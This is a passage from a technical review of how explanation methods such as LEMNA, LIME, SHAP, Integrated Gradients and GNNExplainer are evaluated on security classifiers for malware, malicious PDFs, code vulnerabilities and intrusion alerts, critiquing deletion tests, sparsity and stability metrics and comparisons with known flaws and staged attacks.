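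Guo and colleagues first compared the classifier's output with each explanation method's prediction of it. LEMNA's typical error was 8 to 17 times smaller than LIME's on machine code and about 4.5 times smaller on PDF files. But six linear models can fit a curve more closely than one, and a close fit does not prove that the highest weights belong to the right features.

#### Three tests of the selected features

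They therefore ran three more tests using the highest-scored features. Each test measures how often the classifier gives an altered sample the same label as the original.

- The deduction test removes the selected features from the original sample, so the share should be low.
- The augmentation test copies the selected features' values into a random sample of the other class, so the share should be high.
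- The synthetic test keeps the selected features and gives all the others random values, so the share should again be high.

The deduction test is one point on a deletion curve, and the synthetic test resembles insertion with a random background. In machine code, removing LEMNA's top five bytes lowered the share to 25% or less, and removing the top 35 lowered it almost to zero. With 25 selected bytes, on programs compiled without optimisation, the shares were 5.8% for deduction, 93.9% for augmentation and 98.0% for the synthetic test. For PDF files, copying five features into a file of the other class changed the classifier's answer in 75% of cases. LEMNA clearly beat LIME and random selection in all three tests, and LIME did no better than random selection on PDF files.

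Random selection is a weak baseline for machine code. The evidence for the start of a function is usually close to it, as in the examples Guo and colleagues print, but bytes chosen at random from 200 will mostly be farther away. Always selecting the bytes nearest the start would be a stronger baseline, much like the edge detector in ROAR. Comparing LEMNA with it would show how much of LEMNA's advantage comes from explaining the classifier and how much from selecting bytes near the start.

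Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to correct classifiers' mistakes. For each wrong answer, they replaced the five most misleading features with random values and added the new samples to the training data. After retraining, the PDF classifier missed 10 malicious files instead of 28 and raised 5 false alarms instead of 13. Guo and colleagues seem to have made the added samples from the same errors they counted afterwards, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier would do better on new files.

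### Removing a feature can describe an impossible program

Black pixels at least leave a valid image, but machine code has no neutral value, because even a zero byte has a meaning. For example, the six bytes 55 89 e5 83 ec 18 form three instructions that commonly begin a function. If a tester "removes" the first byte by setting it to zero, the processor reads all six as a single instruction that adds a number to a distant memory location. The attempt to delete one feature has erased all three instructions and left code that no normal compiler would put there.

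Feature lists cause a similar problem because one feature can depend on another. Two of the PDF features record whether a file contains objects and whether it contains JavaScript. JavaScript in a PDF has to be stored in an object, so switching off the first feature while leaving the second on describes a file that cannot exist. Similarly, suppose a detector for phone apps has one feature for each permission an app requests and another for each requested permission its code uses. Setting only the first to zero describes an app that uses a requested permission without having requested it.

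Such inputs are out-of-distribution. LEMNA's augmentation test creates more of them by mixing features from two programs, and its synthetic test does so by filling in most features at random. LEMNA also learns from such inputs, so a good result on the deduction test may show only that it can predict how the classifier reacts to impossible programs.

The remedies for images do not transfer easily to programs. Averaging two neighbouring pixels gives a plausible pixel, but doing the same with bytes produces part of an unrelated instruction. BackX could replace trigger pixels with those of a clean copy, but an analyst studying malware rarely has a harmless version of the same program.

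## Six explanation methods tested on four security systems

Guo and colleagues compared LEMNA only with LIME and random selection. Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four security systems, in a paper released in 2019 and revised in 2020. Three of the methods are white-box (the gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP) and three are black-box (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA). Nobody knew the correct scores for any of the systems, so the paper tested accuracy mainly by removal. Five other criteria cover what a security analyst needs in practice. Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP for security software in general. Their results support this for the four systems tested, but much of the two methods' lead comes from one system, and later studies have only partly reproduced that lead.

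### The systems

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors and trained them on the original data.

| System | What it detects | Input | Type of network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Malicious Android apps | Yes-or-no features, such as permissions and network addresses | Fully connected | 98.0% |
| DAMD | Malicious Android apps | The app's instructions, up to about 530,000 of them | Convolutional | 94.9% |
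| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 yes-or-no features | Fully connected | 99.4% |
| VulDeePecker | Flaws in C and C++ code | 50 tokens (words and symbols) of code | Recurrent | 90.8% |

The datasets vary greatly in size. Drebin+ has 129,013 apps, while DAMD has only 2,123. VulDeePecker replaces variable and function names with placeholders such as VAR0 and FUN0, and cuts longer pieces of code to 50 tokens.

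All six methods work on all of these networks. Warnecke and colleagues left out Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation because neither supports recurrent networks, and DeepLIFT because it is closely related to Integrated Gradients.

They first checked whether the choice of method matters at all. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scored features from methods $i$ and $j$, their overlap is

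$$\mathrm{IS}(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

Warnecke and colleagues measured how much the methods' top ten features overlapped, using the top 50 for DAMD. Two methods that share four of their top ten features have an overlap of 0.4. The methods often gave different results, and for VulDeePecker all six produced a different top ten.

### The six criteria

Descriptive accuracy is the deletion curve from the previous section, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Warnecke and colleagues removed yes-or-no features by setting them to zero. For DAMD, they replaced an instruction with one that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker, a token with a vector of zeros.

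Sparsity measures whether an explanation singles out a few features, because an analyst can't inspect thousands. The scores are scaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, and $h$ is their histogram. The "mass around zero" is the share of scores within a distance $r$ of zero:

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(s)\, ds$$

Warnecke and colleagues report the area under this curve for $r$ from 0 to 1. A larger area means a sparser explanation. The area equals 1 minus the average size of the scaled scores. If eight of ten scores are 0 and the others are 0.6 and 1.0, the average is 0.16 and the area is 0.84. One extreme score can make an explanation look sparse, because scaling then pushes all the others towards zero.

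Completeness here means that a method produces a usable explanation for every possible input. For Integrated Gradients, the same word means that the scores add up to the change in output. Stability is the overlap between the top features from repeated runs on the same input, and it should be close to 1. Efficiency means that the method does not delay an analyst's work, though Warnecke and colleagues set no fixed time limit.

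An explanation method is robust if nobody can manipulate an input so that the explanation no longer matches the prediction. Warnecke and colleagues ran no experiments on this, but rated all six methods weak because earlier research had shown that altered inputs can change an explanation while the prediction stays the same, or the reverse. They add that it is hard to judge how serious this threat is for security software. Much of the earlier research used images, which allow tiny changes, whereas a yes-or-no feature can only flip and altered code may stop working.

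An explanation method can do poorly on a robustness test because the network's prediction changed. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added faint noise to an image and found that the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. An explanation should change when the prediction does, so they propose comparing explanations only between inputs that the network scores nearly the same.

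### The main results

The table gives averages over the four systems from the final version of the study.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
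| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

(The study's own summary lists 0.05 seconds for LRP, but that is the sum of its times on the four systems. The text also puts both recommended methods under 50 milliseconds, which is not true of Integrated Gradients.)

The differences in speed are largest on DAMD, where LEMNA took 690 seconds per app and LRP took 13 milliseconds. For the largest app, LEMNA took about an hour. The times for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA exclude the time spent creating altered copies of the input and running the network on them.

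Sparsity also matters in practice. In one malicious app, 14 instructions had a scaled score above 0.2 with LRP, compared with 2,048 with LEMNA. LEMNA's low sparsity on code is partly deliberate, because its fused lasso constraint spreads scores over neighbouring features.

The deletion areas for the separate systems show where the ranking comes from:

| Method | Drebin+ | DAMD | Mimicus+ | VulDeePecker |
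|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.206 | 0.574 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.213 | 0.625 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.919 | 0.257 | 0.571 |
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.213 | 0.856 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.405 | 0.764 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.565 | 0.869 |

On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal had much effect. Excluding DAMD, the average gap between Integrated Gradients and LIME shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06, and on VulDeePecker LIME matches Integrated Gradients.

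The gradient and LRP give almost identical results on the two systems with yes-or-no features. This is expected if those networks use ReLUs, because a common form of LRP then equals gradient times input, and multiplying by a feature value of 1 changes nothing. These two systems are therefore a poor test of whether LRP improves on the plain gradient.

LIME beat LEMNA on all four systems. Guo and colleagues had found the opposite on PDF files, where LIME did no better than random selection. The two studies used the same kind of PDF features, but Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods and gave LEMNA three linear models instead of six. Differences like these may explain the reversal, so both results call for caution.

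### Why SHAP returned empty explanations for harmless apps

For one harmless app in the Drebin+ data, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. This happened because SHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input. If the network gives every copy the same label, the best fit is a constant and all the weights are zero.

A detector might label an app malicious only if the app can both send text messages and read the phone's identity. If we make many copies of a malicious app and randomly switch each of these features off half of the time, the detector still labels a quarter of the copies malicious and the rest harmless, so the linear model gives weight to both features. A harmless app lacks at least one of the two features, and switching features off can't add a missing one, so every copy is still labeled harmless.

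Real detectors behave similarly, because a few features make an app malicious while a great many are associated with harmless apps. Warnecke and colleagues found that a method can sometimes work with as few as 5% of the copies in the opposite class. About 97% of the malicious apps in Drebin+ reached that level, but only 24% of the harmless ones did (31% in the paper's text). In DAMD the shares were 95% and 6%. On average across the four systems, a third of inputs fell short of 5%. These inputs are at risk of a poor explanation, though some may still get a usable one.

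The zeros are correct in the invented example, where no removal changes anything, but they are probably wrong for Drebin+. Most apps in that dataset are harmless, and the deletion area for Integrated Gradients could hardly be as low as 0.446 if none of the harmless apps' features affected the network's score. Warnecke's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, classes such results as "degenerated" and attributes them to a regression problem without a meaningful solution. A different baseline might help. If "switching off" a feature meant replacing it with its value in a malicious app, some copies would change class.

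### Repeatable output is not correct output

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP each carry out a fixed calculation, so two runs on the same input always agree, even if the formula is wrong. Guided Backpropagation is also perfectly repeatable, but it failed the original randomisation test. Fixing the random numbers in LIME would raise its overlap to 1 without making its scores more accurate.

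A program that names the same ten features for every input and gives all the others zero would get top scores for stability, completeness, efficiency and sparsity without using the network at all. Of the five criteria that Warnecke and colleagues measured, only the removal test would reveal the problem. They note that a sparse explanation can highlight a few meaningless features, but an overall rating that weights all the criteria equally still gives a lot of credit for properties unrelated to faithfulness.

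An unstable result is more informative than a stable one. If two runs share only three of their top ten features, at least one list must be largely wrong, unless many features are about equally important. But the instability may come from using too few samples. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA 500 altered copies per input, far too few to determine the weights of a linear model with hundreds of thousands of features. On DAMD, the overlap was at most 0.04 for any of the three black-box methods. With the 135 PDF features, it was between 0.30 and 0.45, compared with about 0.07 for random lists. More copies would probably help, but would make run times even longer.

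Outside auditors often cannot see a network's parameters, so Warnecke and colleagues also trained substitute networks on the original's outputs and applied LRP to the substitutes. For Drebin+, the substitutes' top features had an overlap of about 0.85 with each other but only about 0.7 with the original's. An auditor who relied on the agreement among three substitutes would overestimate how well their explanations matched the original's. For Mimicus+, the overlap with the original was about 0.55.

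The two top-rated methods can also contradict each other. The thesis repeats the tables and ranking from 2020 and adds LRP's explanation to an example with a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The code reserves room for 50 characters, fills a second buffer with a function called `wmemset`, and then copies 100 characters into the first with `memmove`. Each method would give the same scores on every run, but they disagreed about `wmemset`. Integrated Gradients scored the call as evidence of a flaw, while LRP scored it as evidence against one and scored `memmove` as important.

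### Features that have little to do with security

Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as an analyst might and found artefacts in the data for all four systems. For the PDF detector, they listed the features that Integrated Gradients ranked highest and counted how often each occurred. The table shows some of these features.

| Feature | Counts as evidence that the file is | Present in harmless files | Present in malicious files |
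|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript count | Malicious | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Trailer count | Malicious | 89.3% | 97.7% |
| Average page position | Malicious | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Font count | Harmless | 98.4% | 20.8% |

JavaScript is a sensible warning sign, since malicious PDF files often use it. But it is so common in the malicious half of this dataset that a network can do well by checking for little else. Such a network might miss a malicious file that contains no JavaScript. Warnecke and colleagues regard the number of trailers (a structural part of every PDF file) and the number of US letter-size pages as artefacts, because neither has much to do with security.

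Drebin+ often labelled apps harmless because they use a touchscreen, appear in the phone's app launcher and have permission to use the internet. Malicious apps have these features too. The explanations for malicious apps made more sense, with high scores for permission to send text messages and for reading the phone's identity. In VulDeePecker, many of the highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that the network had memorised details of its training data. Cutting the code to 50 tokens had also removed parts that an analyst would need to recognise the flaw.

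A high score for a semicolon might also be an error by the explanation method. The counts for the PDF features are stronger evidence because they come straight from the data. They confirm that JavaScript separates the two classes in this dataset.

### What deletion to zero rewards

Practically every PDF file, harmless or malicious, has the page feature in the table, so as a yes-or-no feature it can't help tell them apart. Yet Integrated Gradients ranked it among the top features for malicious files. A likely reason is the all-zero baseline. The network has hardly ever seen a file without this feature, so setting it to zero may well change the output.

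Suppose the score for "malicious" is $f = 3p + 2j$, where $p$ is the page feature and $j$ is the presence of JavaScript. For a malicious file with $p = j = 1$, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $(3, 2)$ and ranks the page feature first. With a typical harmless file as the baseline, $p = 1$ and $j = 0$, it gives $(0, 2)$ and ranks JavaScript first, which is what an analyst would want to know. But the less useful ranking does better on the removal test, where a lower average score is better. Deleting the page feature first lowers the score from 5 to 2 and then to 0, an average of 1, while deleting JavaScript first lowers it to 3 and then to 0, an average of 1.5.

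A removal test that sets features to zero therefore favours methods that measure contributions relative to zero. This probably helped Integrated Gradients against the plain gradient, which has no baseline, and would have helped it against any method with a more realistic baseline. It does not explain the poor results of LIME and SHAP, because Warnecke and colleagues describe both as also setting features to zero. Those results are more likely due to too few samples and failed regressions. Warnecke mentions in the thesis that a tester could replace zero with a neutral baseline suited to the task, but the reported results still come from setting features to zero.

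### Later comparisons

Three later studies tested several of the same methods on security data. The first column below repeats the 2020 deletion areas for PDF files, where lower is better. The other two show faithfulness scores from studies published in 2024 and 2025, where higher is better.

| Method | PDF files, 2020 (lower is better) | PDF files, 2024 (higher is better) | Intrusion alerts, 2025 (higher is better) |
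|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.206 | 0.777 | 0.176 |
| Gradient | 0.213 | 0.105 | – |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.421 |
| SHAP | 0.565 | – | 0.396 |
| DeepLIFT | – | – | 0.756 |

#### PDF files again

The 2024 column comes from Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024), who summarise their earlier research in *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications*. They trained a new network on the same collection of PDF files. Integrated Gradients again came first, but the plain gradient, which nearly matched it in 2020, came last. This may be because Warnecke and colleagues had converted all the features to yes-or-no values. With ordinary counts, the gradient doesn't account for how large a feature's value is.

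The features also changed. In this study, the top ten from Integrated Gradients included no JavaScript count and began with three features about the position of images in the file. A malware expert with ten years of experience said they would prefer a method only if it ranked exactly those three first. The expert also asked whether the methods disagreed because of the methods themselves or because of the model, but the scores cannot distinguish between the two. Bhusal and colleagues warn that quantitative metrics alone give misleading results. In a second test, on computer logs, a high-scoring event surprised another expert, who asked for a confidence level for each ranking.

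#### Intrusion alerts

Integrated Gradients did worst in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, by Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025). They used real alerts from the security team at Tallinn University of Technology, recorded over 60 days in 2022. A recurrent network classified the alerts as important or irrelevant with 99.6% accuracy, and the researchers used four methods to explain 2,000 of its decisions.

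Their faithfulness score differs from a deletion curve. It picks random groups $S$ of features, sets each group to a baseline value, and correlates the change in output with the sum of the group's scores $e_i$:

$$\mathrm{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} e_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the group set to its baseline. The deletion curve depends only on the order of the features, while this correlation also depends on the size of every score, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other. The correlation may also be noisy. If the network's confidence is very high, resetting a few features often doesn't change the output, and the correlation then depends on a handful of groups. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation of the correlation across alerts was 0.38, about twice its mean.

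The gap between Integrated Gradients, which came last, and DeepLIFT, which came first, is harder to explain, because Warnecke and colleagues had treated the two as near substitutes. The version of SHAP in this study builds on DeepLIFT, yet it scored about half as high. Settings such as the baseline probably account for some of these differences, so a recommendation to use Integrated Gradients is of little use unless it specifies them.

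Kalakoti and colleagues also asked the security team which five features matter most. Comparing the explanations with the team's choices tests plausibility, not faithfulness. On average, DeepLIFT's top features included 68% of the five, and Integrated Gradients' top features included 34%. A second measure, the share of the total score on those five features, averaged 0.78 for DeepLIFT with a standard deviation of 25. Averages of this measure are not meaningful because its denominator is the sum of positive and negative scores, which can be close to zero.

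Integrated Gradients did have the most concentrated scores of the four methods, in line with the sparsity results from 2020.

#### XSEC

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, take a different approach with XSEC, a network that produces its own explanations. During training, it learns ten prototypes for each class, which are typical patterns stored as lists of numbers. Each prototype $j$ has a mask $m_j$ that keeps some input features and blanks out the rest. The network encodes the features that remain and measures their distance $d_j$ from the prototype. A small distance gives a high similarity:

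$$s_j = \log\frac{d_j^2 + 1}{d_j^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, prevents division by zero. The class prediction depends only on these similarities. To explain a prediction, XSEC takes the predicted class's prototypes with the highest similarities and adds up their masks, each weighted by its prototype's similarity. If two prototypes have similarities of 2 and 1 and masks $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, the feature scores are $(2,3,1)$.

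The same masks apply to every input, so all explanations for a class are combinations of ten fixed lists of features. This makes the explanations fast to produce and repeatable, but limits how closely they can describe an unusual file. The network is also slightly less accurate than ordinary ones on most of the five datasets, averaging 97.3% compared with 98.4% for a convolutional network.

One of the datasets again consists of 10,000 PDF files with 135 features, which allows a rough comparison with 2020.

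| Method | Sparsity, 2020 | Sparsity, 2026 | Overlap between runs, 2020 | Overlap between runs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.858 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gradient | 0.856 | 0.859 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.446 | 0.116 |
| LEMNA | 0.727 | 0.970 | 0.304 | 0.381 |
| SHAP | 0.716 | 0.942 | 0.411 | 0.170 |

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA were unstable both times, though their order changed. They were more stable on smaller sets of features, and SHAP reached 0.77 on phishing websites with 38 features. The order of speed also stayed the same, with the gradient fastest and LEMNA slowest. But LEMNA and SHAP went from the two least sparse methods to the two sparsest in this table, possibly because Shreekumar and colleagues kept the features as standardised numbers instead of converting them to yes-or-no values.

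Shreekumar and colleagues measured faithfulness with the three tests that Guo and colleagues had designed for LEMNA, but replaced features with random values instead of zeros. XSEC consistently beat LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient, but Shreekumar and colleagues do not claim that it consistently beat Integrated Gradients. Occlusion, which covers up features and records the change in output, did best when the test removed the top features, as expected, because it measures nearly the same thing as that test.

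Shreekumar and colleagues' case study uses a network traffic dataset in which a packet setting called the minimum time to live is 31 for most harmless connections and usually higher for attacks. They acknowledge that this pattern is specific to the dataset, which makes it look like an artefact. XSEC ranked the setting in its top three for two examples, while LIME and SHAP ranked it between 8th and 31st. The researchers count this in XSEC's favour, but LIME and SHAP were explaining a different model, which may have relied on the setting less. XSEC also labelled a harmless connection with a value of 254 as an attack. Its explanation again included the setting, so an analyst could have seen a likely reason for the mistake.

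## Checking explanations against known attacks and vulnerabilities

A removal test compares an explanation only with the model's output. In security, researchers can often compare the explanation with outside records too. Public reports of software flaws usually link to the patch that fixed the code, a crash has an exact location, and the organisers of a staged attack know each step the attackers took. If a detector flags a function as vulnerable, a tester can look up the flawed lines and check whether the explanation highlights them.

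These records identify what matters to the outcome, which may differ from what the detector relies on. Experimenters who plant a backdoor trigger make the model rely on it, but nobody makes a vulnerability detector rely on the flaw. Suppose a detector has learned to flag every function with "parse" in its name, because such functions were often vulnerable in its training data. It correctly flags `parse_header`, which has an unsafe memory copy in line 7. An explanation that highlights the name in line 1 is faithful but scores zero because it misses the flaw. An explanation that highlights line 7 gets a perfect score, although the detector did not use that line. Agreement with a known flaw is therefore evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

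### One flaw can have several locations

*Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in Libxml2, a library that reads XML files. One of its functions appends one piece of text to another. It calls a helper to count the characters in the existing text, then reserves memory for the combined length and copies the new text in. If the existing text is extremely long, the counter overflows and turns negative. The function then reserves too little memory, and the copy writes past the end of it.

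The error begins at the counter in line 6, and the program crashes at the copy in line 31. The maintainers' patch added a check in lines 24 and 25. They could instead have changed the type of number the helper returns, which would have put the patch in a different function. A tester can therefore get three different answers when asking which line is vulnerable.

The detector in this example, ReVeal, represents code as a graph. The nodes are pieces of code, and the edges record syntax, the order of execution or the flow of data. Three explanation methods highlighted different lines:

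- SmoothGrad highlighted the counter and the line that returns its value.
- Grad-CAM highlighted the call to the helper and a line that comes after the crash.
- GNNExplainer, which searches for the part of a graph that best preserves the prediction, highlighted the line that reserves the memory.

When Ganz and colleagues deleted SmoothGrad's two lines, ReVeal no longer classified the code as vulnerable. When they deleted GNNExplainer's line, it still did. They count this against the removal test, because GNNExplainer had come closer to the crash. But the same result suggests that SmoothGrad was more accurate about what ReVeal used. (Deleting the counter also removes the cause of the overflow, so ReVeal's new answer may even have been correct.)

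### Crashes as a reference

Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, compared twelve explanation methods on three graph-based detectors without any record of the vulnerable lines, since such records rarely exist in practice. One of their measures was how much accuracy a detector lost when they removed the nodes that a method scored highest. SmoothGrad did best on a detector for flaws in Java programs, where removing less than 10% of the nodes brought accuracy close to chance.

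Yet SmoothGrad gave high importance only to edges that record syntax, in both vulnerable and safe code. PGExplainer, a method designed for graphs, did worse on removal, with an area of 0.22 compared with SmoothGrad's 0.34 (higher is better), but it gave more weight to data flow, which many flaws depend on. Ganz and colleagues found that several other methods also scored well on removal while highlighting unimportant code, and took this as a hint that the detectors had learned artefacts. Removal scores were also uneven, and on ReVeal only one of the twelve methods beat random scores.

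For their 2023 study, Ganz and colleagues got an outside reference by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs until it crashes, and a directed fuzzer steers towards chosen lines. They took the ten highest-scored lines in each flagged function, ran a directed fuzzer towards them for an hour, and replayed any crash in a debugger. They did this five times for three programs with known flaws. The table shows the share of highlighted lines that ran before the crash and how far those lines were from it. LineVul and VulDeeLocator are detectors that produce their own explanations from attention weights.

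| Source of the highlighted lines | Ran before the crash (higher is better) | Distance to the crash, in seconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 |
| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.3% | 0.097 |
| Random lines in the vulnerable function | 8.2% | 0.124 |

Every method did better than picking lines at random on both measures, but most only narrowly on the first. Even with GNNExplainer, about 85% of the highlighted lines did not run before the crash. This may be partly because the number of highlighted lines was fixed at ten, even when only a few mattered.

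The removal test ranked the methods differently. On ReVeal, it ranked Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad above the two graph methods, and LineVul's removal scores were up to 400% higher than those of the separate explanation methods. Ganz and colleagues conclude that graph methods highlight vulnerabilities best and that removal tests give high scores to methods that highlight learned artefacts. The first conclusion is about finding flaws, for which a crash is a sensible reference, but it does not imply that GNNExplainer describes the detectors better. If a detector relies on an artefact, a removal test should give a high score to the method that finds it.

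On a third measure, the rate at which the fuzzer found crashes, a graph method came first in four of six combinations of detector and program, though one of those wins was by 2.15 to 2.14. When the fuzzer targeted the lines SmoothGrad picked out, it also reproduced one known crash in about 15 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for an undirected fuzzer. Targeting random lines in the same function might have saved much of that time, since they would also have steered the fuzzer to the right part of the program.

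The reference depends partly on the methods under test, because the fuzzer searches near the lines that a method highlighted. Two methods may therefore be scored on different crashes. A method can also benefit from an unrelated bug nearby, though Ganz and colleagues expect such coincidences to be rare. Flaws that cause no crash, or that the fuzzer cannot reach within the hour, do not count.

### Using a mismatch as a warning

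Tung, Du and colleagues (2025), in *UNTRUSTVUL*, use the comparison to judge the detector rather than the explanation. They collected about 115,000 cases in which one of four detectors had correctly flagged a vulnerable function. They measured the overlap between the lines the explanation highlighted and the vulnerable ones as intersection over union (IOU), as in the tests with backdoor triggers, and called a prediction untrustworthy if the IOU was 0.5 or less. By this standard, between 64% and 93% of predictions were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and the dataset. About half of the cases came from one detector on one dataset of mostly synthetic flaws.

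In one example, LineVul was almost 100% confident that a function was vulnerable. The flaw is in line 7, which opens a file without checking whether its name points to another file. LineVul gave that line 8% of its total attention weight and 27% to line 5, which is in a branch that never leads to line 7. In general, a detector's confidence didn't help identify such cases, since its correlation with the overlap was between $-0.19$ and 0.11 for the four detectors.

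The threshold is strict enough that an explanation fails if it highlights the only vulnerable line plus two others, an overlap of 1/3. The reference labels also contain errors. For three of the four datasets, Tung and colleagues had to infer the vulnerable lines from patches. They included lines that the patch deleted or changed and lines that depend on what it added, and they acknowledge that some of these may be harmless.

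Developers do not know the vulnerable lines in new code, so UntrustVul, the tool that Tung and colleagues built, estimates the overlap's verdict without them. Three language models for code vote on whether each highlighted line resembles lines from past vulnerabilities. The tool then checks whether each remaining line can affect a line that does, through the flow of data or the order of execution. It combines the results in a score:

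$$T = \sum_i \frac{s_i + s_{n(i)}}{1 + r_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the importance of line $i$, $r_i$ is the number of steps from it to the nearest line that looks vulnerable, and $s_{n(i)}$ is the importance of that nearest line. A line that looks vulnerable has $r_i = 0$ and adds only $s_i$, and a line that cannot affect any such line adds nothing. In the example, line 7 looks vulnerable and adds 0.08. Line 3 is a condition that controls whether line 7 runs. It has an importance of 0.06 and is one step away, so it adds $(0.06 + 0.08)/2 = 0.07$. The total of 0.15 is low, which marks the prediction as untrustworthy.

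Tung and colleagues report F1 scores of at least 0.82 for UntrustVul, but F1 is a poor measure when most cases belong to one class. On the BigVul dataset, 81% of LineVul's predictions and 93% of those from another detector, SVulD, were untrustworthy. A rule that called every prediction untrustworthy would have F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.96, higher than UntrustVul's 0.86 and 0.82. AUC is more informative because such a rule would score 0.5. UntrustVul's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.88.

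The tool can therefore predict with moderate success whether an explanation will match the flaw. Tung and colleagues state that they measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but they interpret a mismatch as a sign that the detector relied on irrelevant code. A poor explanation could also cause a mismatch. For LineVul and SVulD, the highlighted lines came from attention weights, and Zhou and colleagues had found that attention weights miss words that a model was certain to use.

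### Deleting the steps of a documented attack

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts from the detector KAIROS and checks the explanations using a documented attack and removal tests. KAIROS represents a computer's activity log as a graph whose nodes are programs, files and network connections, and whose edges are events, such as one program starting another. It is trained to predict the type of each event from earlier activity. It flags an event as unusual when the prediction error is large, and raises an alert when a period contains enough unusual events.

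Dhanuka and Rastogi's test case is an attack that the US defence research agency DARPA staged and recorded in April 2018. The attackers made a web server start a command shell, then used the shell to read files and send data out. The detector, KAIROS, raised an alert for the 75-minute period in which this happened. The researchers ranked the events with GraphMask, which searches for a small set of edges that preserves the detector's output. They then deleted individual edges and reran the detector.

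| Deleted event | GraphMask score | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell accesses a library file | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell contacts an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service writes to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Scheduler accesses a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

The three top edges belong to the attack, and deleting any one of them stopped the alert. This is better evidence than a match with the attack alone, because it also shows that the alert depended on those edges. But the test covers only one attack and five edges and doesn't compare other ways of ranking them, and GraphMask already selects edges for their effect on the output. Dhanuka and Rastogi judged the match by reading the explanations and did not score it.

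The paper reports that removing the edges GNNExplainer highlighted lowered the model's probability by 0.82 on average, while keeping only those edges lowered it by 0.15. Both results are good under the definition given beside the second number, where lower is better. Elsewhere, the paper defines the second measure so that higher is better, and a sample output shows a value of 0.81.

KAIROS also raised some false alarms after the attack, including one for unusual but harmless system maintenance. The explanation for that alarm identified the maintenance events. Dhanuka and Rastogi consider this a correct account of an oversensitive detector, but it would fail completely if compared with the attack record.

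### Telling a wrong explanation from a wrong detector

Removal and agreement with a documented flaw can each go either way, which gives four combinations. The studies above contain an example of each.

| | Highlighted part matches the flaw or attack | Highlighted part does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting it changes the result a lot | The web server starting a shell (GraphMask) | Nodes joined by syntax edges in Java code (SmoothGrad) |
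| Deleting it changes little | The line that reserves memory in Libxml2 (GNNExplainer) | The root of the code graph (several methods) |

The upper right case suggests that the detector relies on something other than the flaw. In the lower left case, the explanation is plausible but may be unfaithful, and in the lower right case it is probably wrong. Several methods gave a high score to the root, which represents a whole function or file and so cannot show where a flaw is. When Ganz and colleagues removed the roots in their 2021 study, accuracy fell by 8%, 5% and 0% on the three detectors. They concluded that the bias toward the root came from the explanations rather than the detectors.

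Deletion can produce an invalid program or leave a second copy of the same information in place. A cleaner test changes the suspected artefact to another ordinary value and leaves the flaw unchanged. For the invented detector that looks for "parse", the tester would rename `parse_header` to `read_header`. The tester can also apply the patch and keep the name, and both versions are valid programs.

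If renaming the function stops the detector from flagging it but patching does not, the detector relies on the name, and the explanation that highlighted the name was right. If only patching stops the detector from flagging it, that explanation was wrong. If neither change alone has an effect, the detector may use a third feature, or either the name or the flaw may be enough to trigger it. Making both changes at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

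Tung and colleagues used Rahman and others' method to run a version of this test as a baseline for their tool. They renamed variables to names common in the opposite class and called a prediction untrustworthy if it changed. On BigVul, this method had an F1 score of 0.03 for LineVul and 0.52 for SVulD. Given the shares of untrustworthy predictions, these scores imply that renaming changed about 2% of LineVul's untrustworthy predictions and more than a third of SVulD's.

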